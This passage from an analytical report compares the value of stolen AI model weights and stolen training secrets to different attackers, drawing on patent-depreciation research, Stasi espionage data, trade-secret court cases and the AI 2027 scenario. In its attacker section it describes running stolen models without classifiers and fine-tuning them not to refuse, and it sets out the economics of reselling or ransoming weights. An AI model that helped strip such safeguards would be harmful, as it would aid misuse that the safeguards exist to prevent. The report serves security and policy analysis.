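| 3 years | 27 | 0% | 1 |

In this example, the rival 18 months behind gains most, but only because of the made-up assumption that rivals three years behind can absorb nothing. If that limit were one year, a rival six months behind would gain most. Better AI agents would let every rival absorb a larger share of the stolen knowledge, and would shift the largest gain towards weaker rivals.

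Leading Chinese developers probably belong near the top of the table. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1, and engineers that capable could use nearly everything they stole. But discovering new techniques also takes large experiments, and these companies can run far fewer of them than the leader. Stolen experimental results would therefore be worth more to them than their short lag suggests.

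A weaker programme, such as a government laboratory with new chips and no experienced team, would have much more trouble. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship that matched Britain's Dreadnought, but when they wrote, China was struggling to upgrade its fighters to match American ones. A training recipe should be easier to copy than a fighter, because code can be copied exactly and engineers can test much of it in hours without building a factory. Still, a programme that has never trained a large model would have to build a team first, and the recipe would be becoming outdated in the meantime.

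Cohen and Levinthal warn of "lockout", in which an organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer judge new developments, and catching up becomes increasingly expensive. Catching up is easier in AI than in most fields because a new team can practise on fully published recipes such as Instella-MoE's. The team could also start with less than a whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief with few resources might use a stolen insight to close one specific gap in its abilities.

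## How do economists and courts value secret knowledge?

Long before anyone stole an AI model, economists had to find ways to value knowledge that nobody sells, because companies in every industry keep most of their research for their own use. Governments also need these estimates because they count research as an investment in their national accounts and must decide how fast to write it off.

### How fast research loses its value

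An idea doesn't wear out as a machine does, so economists measure its depreciation by how fast the owner's income from it falls.

Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated this rate from patent fees. In several European countries, patent owners had to pay a fee every year to keep a patent, and the fee rose as the patent aged. A sensible owner pays only while the patent earns more than the fee. The share of patents that owners still renew after t years is then

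P(t) = k × e<sup>−β(f + δ)t</sup>

where f is the yearly growth of the fee, δ is the rate at which income from a patent falls, β describes how unequal patents are in value, and k is a constant. Fees grew by about 8.5% a year in the Netherlands and 14.3% in Switzerland. By comparing countries, Pakes and Schankerman could separate the effect of rising fees from the effect of falling income.

Using renewals from the 1930s in four countries, they put δ at 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.36), so income from a patent halves in about 2.8 years. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed rates of 4% to 7%. A survey from the 1960s supports the higher figure. Companies said the results of their product research were "virtually obsolete" after about nine years. If that means a tenth of the original income was left, the rate was 26%.

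A patent also gives its owner a legal right to stop copying, which a trade secret doesn't. Pakes and Schankerman thought this might make their estimate too low for research in general.

*Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) used a method that also covers unpatented research. Li and Hall assumed that research takes two years to produce results and that a company keeps spending on it until the last dollar earns only a normal return, which they set at 8.9%. They then looked for the depreciation rate that best explained each American industry's research spending, using one dataset of listed companies and another of whole industries.

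| Industry | Yearly rate, listed companies | Yearly rate, whole industry | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 53.5% | 36.3% | 0.9–1.5 years |
| Software | 35.0% | 30.8% | 1.6–1.9 years |
| Semiconductors | 29.3% | 22.6% | 2.0–2.7 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 15.1% | 11.2% | 4.2–5.8 years |

The ranking is plausible, since strong patents protect drugs and computer makers replace their products quickly. The exact rates are much less certain. For car makers, the whole-industry rate is 73% if research earns a normal return and 12% if it earns only 1%. Li and Hall also list an earlier study by Hall that put the rate for computers and scientific instruments at −5% by one method and 31% by another. Britain's statistics office gave up on separate rates for different industries and uses 16% for all of them.

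AI secrets probably lose value faster than any of these rates suggest. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an unchanged recipe falls to a third of the best available efficiency in a year, a loss of 67%. That is about twice the rate for software, although the two figures aren't quite comparable because Li and Hall's rates describe the income from all of an industry's research, including small improvements that companies keep using for years.

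Part of this loss comes from leaks. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. The 14-month gap between the first reports of OpenAI's Q* and DeepSeek's published recipe is in the same range. If Mansfield's averages held for AI, stealing the details of a new method would typically give the thief a head start of at most about a year.

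### What East Germany gained from spying

The best evidence on what stolen knowledge does for a thief comes from the Cold War. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate how much spying helped East German industry. An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and methods in detail.

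The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The typical informant supplied four, but one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. The Stasi labelled each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match items to 16 industries. About two thirds of the matched items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. State companies could also request specific material. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered chip technology and a sample in 1988.

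Glitz and Meyersson measured total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its labour and equipment don't explain. For each industry, they compared how much West Germany's lead changed over three years with how much information had arrived in the previous three years, relative to the industry's output. They allowed for patenting in both countries, the size of the lead at the start, lasting differences between industries, and events that affected every industry in the same year. An industry that received one standard deviation more information reduced the lead by an extra 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale.

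This comparison could mislead if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. New technology in the West could also have widened the gap and given informants more to steal. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at changes in the flow of information that had little to do with the Stasi's current plans. One test used only informants already active in 1970. Another used productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. The estimated effect was about a third larger than in the original comparison in the first test, and two and a half times as large in the second.

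They also checked whether the stolen information predicted how 18 other developed countries performed relative to West Germany. East Germany didn't share the information with those countries, so there should have been no link, and in 17 of the 18 they found no significant one. The exception was Luxembourg, where the link was weak and ran in the opposite direction.

The published version concludes that, without spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The earlier version put East German productivity at about 35% of West Germany's in 1989, so a drop of that size would have left it at 30%, but that version implied a drop of only about 6%. The estimate more than doubled between versions, so it is clearly sensitive to the method, but both versions found that spying produced a real gain and left most of the productivity gap in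 place.

In electronics, spying slowed but did not stop East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. West German productivity was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the gap would have reached 562% without spying.

From 1980 the Stasi graded much of the material it received, and evaluators rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the average and "valuable" items, which made up most of the material, had no measurable effect. Some items that the Stasi rated poorly also seem to have helped. Spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters.

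Stolen information also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. An industry that received one standard deviation more stolen information later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, a drop equal to roughly half the East German average. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, considers the programme a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because productivity rose even after allowing for the lost research. But they add that East German companies lost their main source of technology after reunification in 1990, when their Western competitors had decades of research experience.

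Horst Vogel, who led the Stasi's science and technology section, valued the programme far lower than the economists did. He put its benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s, or about 340 million West German marks at the unofficial exchange rate. The 2017 study's estimate for 1988 was 7.3 billion West German marks, about 20 times as much. Both figures are far above the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget, which its last head put at 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks.

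Some of this probably applies to AI. A thief who copies thousands of files from an AI developer is likely to get most of the value from a few of them. A company that relied on a continuing leak might also neglect its own research and be poorly prepared when the leak ended.

The size of East Germany's gain is a poor guide to the value of stolen AI secrets, however. Theft adds less when there are many legal sources, and Chinese AI developers can read published papers, download open-weight models and pay for access to many closed ones, whereas Western trade embargoes cut East Germany off from much foreign technology. On the other hand, an AI company can test a stolen technique within days, while East German factories needed years to turn a document into better products.

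### How courts put a price on a theft

Valuers price a trade secret in three main ways. They can estimate what it would cost to recreate, how much income it will bring, or what a buyer would pay for it, based on the prices of similar secrets.

The cost method is the easiest to apply because the owner has records of its spending, but spending can be a bad guide to value. DeepSeek used about $294,000 of compute to turn V3 into R1. If reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would, getting the same gain from pretraining alone would have taken roughly $45 million of additional pretraining. The income method avoids this problem, but it requires a forecast of how long the secret will last and how much of a product's profit is due to it. The market method needs comparable sales, and AI companies rarely sell their best training methods to competitors.

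American courts use versions of all three. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can claim both its own losses and the thief's gains, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice (Faegre Drinker, *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd*). The thief's gains can include avoided costs. The law firm Kramer Levin quotes a court that defined these as the owner's research costs that the thief saves by not developing the secret itself. A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, an estimate of what a licence would have cost.

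Courts disagree about when an owner can claim avoided costs. Syntel, an outsourcing company, used secrets belonging to the healthcare software company TriZetto to compete with it, and a jury awarded TriZetto $285 million in avoided costs. In May 2023 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, agreed that Syntel had broken the law but threw out the award. The court reasoned that the secrets had kept their value, that Syntel had not built its own software from them, and that a court order permanently barred Syntel from using them, according to IP Update's *No Lost Value Damages Despite Trade Secret Misappropriation*. On the evidence in that appeal, TriZetto had lost only $8.5 million in profits. A second damages trial ended with a judgment of $70 million for lost profits, according to Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)*.

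Motorola did much better against Hytera, a Chinese company that was struggling to develop its own digital radios in 2006. According to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, Hytera decided to steal Motorola's secrets and code to "leapfrog Motorola". It recruited a Motorola engineer in Malaysia and offered the engineer 600,000 shares. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* reports that the court upheld $135.8 million in compensation for the trade secrets and $271.6 million in punitive damages, which depended partly on how much Hytera had gained. Farella notes that the Seventh Circuit and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, still allow claims for avoided costs.

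An AI developer's claim could therefore depend on where it sued and what the thief had done with the secret. If a rival copied a training recipe but a court stopped it before it had trained a model, the developer would probably recover little of the recipe's development cost under the Second Circuit's reasoning. The developer would have a stronger case if the rival had trained a model with the recipe and then published the method, because the secret would have lost its value. Neither approach would help much against a foreign government that ignored the court.

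### Pricing one secret and one model

An invented example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Suppose a developer finds a training technique with a compute multiplier of 1.5, which cuts the compute needed by a third. The research cost $60 million, mostly for experiments that failed. Without the technique, the developer would spend $600 million a year on training and a rival would spend $90 million. If the rival steals the technique, it stays secret for another six months, and the developer loses $25 million in profits to the rival's better models.

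Suppose instead that a thief takes the weights of a model that would cost $200 million to retrain. The developer expects to earn $1 billion in profit from the model. As in the earlier example, the thief saves about $22 million on work it would otherwise have bought from the developer. The developer could have done this work more cheaply than the thief, and loses about $30 million in profit.

| Measure | Technique | Weights |
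|---|---|---|
| Cost to recreate | $60 million | $200 million |
| Income to the owner | $100 million | $1,000 million |
| Owner's loss from the theft | $25 million | $30 million |
| Thief's gain | $15 million | $22 million |

The highest figure for the technique is nearly seven times the lowest, and the highest for the weights is about 45 times the lowest. The weights are worth ten times as much as the technique when valued by the developer's income, but only 1.2 times as much when valued by the developer's loss. These ratios differ because the developer keeps its own copy after the theft. It can still use the technique and sell access to the model, so it loses only the business that the thief takes.

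Avoided costs exaggerate the thief's gain in both cases. The rival would never have spent $60 million on research to save $15 million on training, so the theft didn't save it $60 million. There would be no market price either, because the rival would pay at most $15 million for a licence to the technique and the developer would want at least $25 million to make up for its lost profits. An accountant who used Li and Hall's 35% depreciation rate for software would still value the technique at $39 million after a year, even though it had stopped being a secret six months earlier.

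The technique could be worth more than the weights if a rival with a larger training budget stole it. If the rival spent $900 million a year on training instead of $90 million, the technique would save it $150 million in six months, nearly seven times what the other thief gained from the weights.

None of these figures includes harm to the public, which can be much larger or smaller than the owner's loss. Customers may benefit from an ordinary commercial theft if it leads to cheaper products, though frequent thefts could discourage companies from paying for research. In East Germany's case, Glitz and Meyersson found almost no effect on West German productivity, probably because the two countries' companies sold in largely separate markets. Yet *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes a 2018 report that relied heavily on their study to estimate that cybertheft costs the European Union up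 to €60 billion in lost growth. A thief's gain is a shaky basis for estimating the victim's loss.

For a dangerous model, the harm to the public could outweigh everything in the table except the cost of training and the owner's income. If stealing the weights created a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million, more than three times the developer's own loss. The probability is invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real one. But the developer would bear only a small part of the harm, so its own losses could greatly understate how much protection the weights need.

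## Which attackers gain more from weights, and which from secrets?

What an attacker can do with a stolen model or training recipe depends mostly on its aims and on whether it can train large models itself, so the same file can be very valuable to one attacker and almost worthless to another. RAND ranks attackers in five levels by how capable they are, but an attacker's skill at breaking in is a poor guide to how it could use what it steals.

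### Attackers that can't train a large model

Criminals and terrorist groups would get most of the value from weights, because few of them would have more than some rented servers or anyone who has trained a frontier model. They could run the stolen model without the developer's classifiers and fine-tune it not to refuse. Those safeguards matter a lot for the most dangerous uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

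A small group might not have the chips to run a stolen frontier model. If it only wants help with fraud or routine hacking, it could download an open-weight model instead.

Some post-training and inference secrets could be worth more than weights to a terrorist group. If a developer had found a cheap way to make any model much better at a dangerous task, the group could apply it to a free model small enough for its own computers. Most secrets, though, mainly make large training runs cheaper or better.

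A criminal could also demand a ransom, and the amount would depend on how much the developer stood to lose from publication. In the earlier hypothetical example, private use of the stolen model cost the developer about $30 million, but publication would put much of its expected $1 billion profit at risk. But the developer could never confirm that the criminal had deleted every copy, which is a good reason not to pay.

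Activists who want to publish a model need no compute of their own. Weights suit them best because anyone with the hardware can use the model on the day it appears, as happened with LLaMA. If they published a training recipe instead, the public would have to wait for someone to train a model with it. An activist who mainly wanted to end one company's lead might still choose the recipe, because it would also help rivals with later models.

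Banerjee considers theft by activist hackers very unlikely unless attacking computer systems becomes far easier than defending them. Banerjee also doubts that a government would publish a stolen model, since the theft would become known and harm its diplomatic relations. Neither point applies to an employee with activist views, who may already have access.

A state with little compute probably wants a model for surveillance, hacking or weapons research. It may have good engineers but too few chips to train anything close to the frontier. Stolen weights are worth a lot to it, particularly if no American company will sell it access, because it would otherwise have to wait for a free model. Training secrets add little on a small cluster. Inference secrets are more useful, because a method that halved the compute needed for each answer would let the state run twice as many copies of the stolen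 model.

### Attackers that can

A company somewhat behind the frontier wants to catch up and sell its own models. It has perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute, and engineers who could use nearly everything it stole. The weights of a released model would give it little that it couldn't get through paid access, though those of an unreleased model would be more tempting. Secrets would improve its later models and show it which experiments to skip.

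A rival at the frontier already has a model about as good as the one it might steal, so the weights are worth little to it. Even a minor secret could be worth a lot to it, because its research budget is so large. But even a very valuable secret might not be worth stealing for a large American company, which has a lot to lose in court and can often get similar knowledge by hiring people.

A major state with its own AI industry, such as China, could use both stolen weights and stolen secrets. Its intelligence services could run the stolen model while its companies shared the secrets. If a continuing leak made compute 1.7 times as effective for both MiniMax and Z.ai, it would add the equivalent of about $250 million of compute, based on the spending that Denain and Wu reported for the two companies. The state could also use several sources to check that a secret was genuine. The Soviet Union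 received the American plutonium bomb design from two separate spies, which gave it more confidence that the design would work and was not a deliberate fake.

For this kind of attacker, weights are probably worth more at first, especially in a crisis, when an intelligence service can't wait for a training run. Secrets are probably worth more over several years if the leak continues.

| Attacker | Aim | Compute and skill | What weights add | What secrets add | Worth more |
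|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorist groups | Money or harm | Very little of either | A model without safeguards | Resale, or a way to improve a free model | Weights, if they can run them |
| Activists | Publication | None needed | A model that others can run at once | Help for other developers | Usually weights |
| State with little compute | Surveillance, hacking, weapons | Some skill, few chips | Abilities it may be unable to buy | Cheaper inference | Weights |
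| Company behind the frontier | Catching up | High skill, perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute | A better teacher, if the model is unreleased | Better models and fewer experiments | Secrets |
| Rival frontier developer | Overtaking | As much as the victim | Very little | Small gains on a very large budget | Secrets |
| Major state with an AI industry | Security and industrial strength | High skill, many chips across several companies | Immediate use by the government | Gains for several companies | Weights at first, secrets over several years |

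These judgements are about typical cases, and the details could reverse some of them. For example, a frontier company that had fallen a year behind would want a rival's weights.

### Selling what a thief can't use

An attacker that can't use a secret may still be able to pass it to someone who can, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. What a stolen item is worth to a thief is then

V = the larger of U and p × B

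Here U is what the thief would gain by using the item, B is what the item is worth to the best buyer the thief can reach, and p is the share of B that the buyer would pay. Suppose a small group spends $100,000 a year on compute and steals secrets with a multiplier of 1.7. It would gain about $70,000 by using them itself. A company with MiniMax's budget would gain about $99 million, so even if the company paid only 1% of that, the group would get $990,000. Resale can therefore make secrets valuable even to a thief with no compute.

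For secrets, p is likely to be low. A buyer can't judge a training recipe without reading it, and after reading it has little reason to pay. The documents could also be fake or out of date. Weights are easier to sell because the thief can let the buyer query the model before handing over the file. The buyer still can't be sure the thief won't sell copies to others.

Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. In the earlier example, a state that couldn't buy access gained $8 million a month from a stolen model, or $64 million in the eight months before it could download an equally good one. If the thief took three months to find this buyer, it could charge at most $40 million. If the free model also came out after four months instead of eight,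 the thief could charge at most $8 million.

Secrets also lose value while the thief looks for a buyer. After three months, the gain from a six-month lead would fall from 1.7-fold to about 1.3-fold. That remaining gain would be worth about $42 million to a company with MiniMax's budget.

Countries outside the race to build the most advanced AI may have more reason to pay for a stolen model than countries in it, because they have fewer ways to get a comparable one. Banerjee's assumption that only countries in the race would buy a stolen model therefore seems too narrow.

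People already trade in other kinds of stolen technical secrets. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes American sanctions in February 2026 against Sergey Zelenyuk and his company, known as Operation Zero, over the theft and resale of American hacking tools. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department also sanctioned an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. Like model weights, a hacking tool works as soon as the buyer runs it, so this trade is better evidence of a possible market for weights than for training recipes.

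### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Court records describe one theft from an AI developer in unusual detail. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped its chips run efficiently in large data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023.

The files described Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), the machines and networks that connect thousands of these chips, and the software that divides work among them. The trade secrets in the indictment concerned the equipment for training models more than the choice of data or training stages, and they did not include any model's weights. Some of the software would count as an algorithmic secret under RAND's broad definition, but the chip designs would mainly help someone who could make chips.

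Less than a month after the copying began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters. In one document, the company referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that supports start-ups, agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake.

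A start-up that doesn't own thousands of chips has little direct use for software that manages them. Zhisuan planned to market its services, and an internal memo listed Chinese government agencies and universities among its intended customers. Ding was therefore closer to a reseller than to a lagging developer stealing training methods for its own models.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google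 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the evidence suggested only that he had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

The seven theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus investment partnerships under the same law it had used against Operation Zero, and barred Americans from making significant investments in them (China Money Network (2026), *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

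The restitution is a poor guide to what the files were worth. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The case is good evidence of what an insider thought worth taking, but not of what a competitor could have gained from the files.

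### When staff move to a competitor

Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI had separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

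Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She dismissed the amended complaint in June and did not let xAI amend it again. In her view, a company does not encourage a new employee to steal trade secrets just by asking them to talk about past work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

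The case ended before a trial, so the rulings don't settle whether any of the employees took valuable secrets. But they suggest why one frontier developer would rarely need to break into another. It can hire people who understand the other company's methods, and their former employer may struggle to win a case unless it can show that the new employer did something wrong.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

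Cases involving secrets are easier to find in the public record than cases involving weights. The best-known loss of a leading model's weights is still the LLaMA leak. But secrets could go missing more often even if weights were worth more to thieves. Employees can only take what they have access to, and Ding's job gave him access to files about chips and data centres. An employee can also remember a simple technique, but not a file of weights.

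Thefts of secrets are also easy to miss. Google discovered Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them. By then it had caught him uploading more files and had learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Google might never have detected a more careful thief.

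Even a company that suspects theft may be unable to prove that a competitor used what was taken. A finished model doesn't include a record of the techniques used to build it, and its developer could have found the same ones independently. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, predicts that whether stolen secrets were used will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. The xAI lawsuit ended before the court had to answer that question.

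Some thefts of weights could have happened without becoming public. A government that had stolen a model would probably run it in secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might not want its customers to know. The small number of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

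## How does the comparison change when AI does AI research?

Weights are worth most to attackers who can't train a large model, because no one learns how to build a better model just by having one. A model that could do AI research would change that, because a thief could run copies of it to find new techniques instead of stealing them one at a time.

### A model that produces secrets

In most AI research, someone reads the results of earlier experiments, suggests a change, writes the code, tests it on a small model, decides whether to run a larger test, and then repeats the process. The changes that work become the developer's algorithmic secrets. If AI systems do most of this work, which is called automated AI research, the developer's weights become the source of its next secrets.

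A thief who stole the weights of an automated researcher would gain both the immediate capability that stolen weights provide and the lasting advantage that stolen secrets provide. The copies could keep finding techniques after the developer had locked the thief out, and the developer would have no way to stop them.

But the thief would have to use its own chips to find those techniques, and it would repeat much of the developer's past work unless it had also stolen the experimental records. Secrets would therefore still help a thief who already had the weights.

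### Aschenbrenner's stolen researcher

When he wrote *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary would steal the weights of an automated researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The adversary could start automating its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would disappear. Aschenbrenner thought both sides would then race ahead with little time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making such systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

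He still put secrets first in 2024 because he believed developers were already inventing the techniques they would need to build such a researcher.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) presents a similar scenario with dates and numbers. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It uses a "progress multiplier" to describe how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time that experiments take.

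In early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes the company's research 1.5 times as fast. Until then, algorithmic secrets were the most damaging thing a thief could take from OpenBrain, but a thief with Agent-1's weights could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal weights, and they debate whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples its research speed and which it does not release. China steals Agent-2 in February.

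The thief in this story gains more by waiting, because Agent-1 originally added half a year of progress to each year of research, while Agent-2 adds two years. A real thief who expected only one chance would have the same reason to wait, so the lack of known thefts of this kind is weak evidence about what will happen later.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes that China is about six months behind before the theft. Dean expects a lead in research speed to compound, since faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. By August 2027 DeepCent has improved the stolen model and is only two months behind, but its research still runs at about half OpenBrain's pace (a multiplier of 10 compared with 25), mainly because it has less compute.

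The theft shortens China's lag in months but doesn't narrow the technological gap. A six-month lag at the speeds OpenBrain had reached before Agent-2 would equal 9 to 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A two-month lag at the tenfold speed OpenBrain reaches in June 2027 would equal 20 months.

Besides the weights, China gets secrets from a spy until August, including the design of Agent-3. Russia also steals secrets but can do little with them because it has no major AI project of its own. AI 2027 treats a second theft of weights as plausible but leaves it out, partly because OpenBrain would by then have made stealing them much slower and more difficult.

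In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The delay affects when such a theft might become worthwhile, but not the argument about what the thief would gain.

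### Do labour or experiments limit research?

Banerjee imagines a thief that steals an unreleased OpenAI model with a multiplier of 5 and uses it to speed up its own research fivefold. Whether the thief would get the full speedup depends on how many copies it could run and on whether research is short of labour or of compute for experiments.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the thief has 10, and their teams are equally large and skilled. The leader's research speed is 1 without AI and 5 with the model.

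If only labour limits research, the leader's staff do 1 unit of work and its copies of the model do another 4. A thief that uses the same share of its compute for copies can run a tenth as many. Those copies do 0.4 units of work, which raises the thief's research speed from 1 to 1.4.

The thief could also use a larger share of its compute to run AI researchers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at one point needs only 6% of its compute to run its 250,000 AI researchers. If the leader in this example also used 6%, the thief could run the same number of copies on 60% of its own compute. It would have few chips left for anything else, but if labour were the only limit on research, it would match the leader's speed.

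If only experiments limit research, extra copies of the model would sit idle until chips were available. The model could still help by choosing better experiments and making fewer mistakes. Suppose it gets five times as much out of each unit of compute. The thief starts with a speed of 0.1, because it can run only a tenth as many experiments as the leader, and the stolen model raises this to 0.5. That is the fivefold gain Banerjee describes, but the leader gets the same gain and is still ten times as fast.

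The truth is probably somewhere in between. One simple way to combine the two is

speed = √(labour × experiments)

where the leader's original labour and experiments each count as 1. The leader then needs 25 times as much labour to work five times as fast. The thief can add a tenth of that extra labour, for a total of 3.4, and its speed rises from 0.32 to 0.58.

| What limits research | Thief's speed without the theft | Thief's speed with it | Leader's remaining advantage | Extra progress for the thief in a year |
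|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, with a tenth as many copies | 1 | 1.4 | 3.6:1 | 4.8 months |
| Labour, with as many copies as the leader | 1 | 5 | 1:1 | 48 months |
| Labour and experiments equally | 0.32 | 0.58 | 8.6:1 | 3.2 months |
| Experiments | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10:1 | 4.8 months |

The last column shows progress in months of the leader's research at its original speed. In three of the four cases, a year of work by the stolen model gives the thief three to five months of extra progress. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the leader's advantage would disappear holds only in the second case.

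The evidence on what limits research is mixed. Barnett's finding that many important techniques took little compute to develop suggests that labour matters a lot, while Denain and Wu's figures for research spending suggest that it matters less. *AI 2027* also assumes strong limits on how much extra labour speeds up research. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30-fold, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

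A thief with more compute would do much better. With half the leader's compute, the thief in this example would reach a speed of 3 if labour were the limit and 2.5 if experiments were. That is 50% to 60% of the leader's speed, close to what DeepCent manages in the scenario, where China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. China reaches half of OpenBrain's compute by merging its companies' research into one national project. The scenario's starting figure of 12% for all of China is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but a single Chinese company would have far less. Aschenbrenner thought China might eventually build more computing capacity than the United States, and his scenario is much more plausible if he is right.

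The example leaves out the AI the thief already has. If an open-weight model already doubled the thief's research speed, the stolen model would add only the speedup beyond that. The example also holds the leader's model fixed. In practice, both sides would use their discoveries to build better AI researchers, and the leader would usually do this faster because it has more compute.

### Why secrets become more valuable too

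If AI speeds up the leader's research by a factor of s, each month of its work contains s times as much progress. The private multiplier from a lead of L years becomes

M = g<sup>s × L</sup>

where g is still the yearly gain in efficiency at the original speed. With threefold progress a year, a month of secrets is ordinarily worth a factor of 1.1. If research runs five times as fast, it is worth about 1.6, and at ten times the speed it is worth 2.5. A spy who once had to pass on secrets for five months to give a rival a certain advantage could then do it in one.

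Stolen weights would also become outdated sooner. Training costs fall fourfold a year. If better algorithms alone account for a threefold fall and start to improve five times as fast, the cost of replacing a model would halve about every six weeks instead of every six months. Only developers who have the new algorithms would see costs fall that quickly. A thief with no better model would still find a stolen automated researcher useful, even if the leading developer had replaced it twice.

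These growth rates couldn't last. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. AI systems working 100 times as fast would run out in about 18 to 37 days. After that, the leader would have few new secrets to lose, and a slower rival could begin to catch up.

While the speed-up lasts, it is possible to compare the two thefts directly. In the simple cases where the thief uses the same share of its compute as the leader, a stolen researcher adds

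(s − 1) × c × t

years of ordinary progress, where c is the thief's compute as a fraction of the leader's and t is how many years the thief runs the model. A full set of secrets adds whatever progress separates the two sides at the time of the theft.

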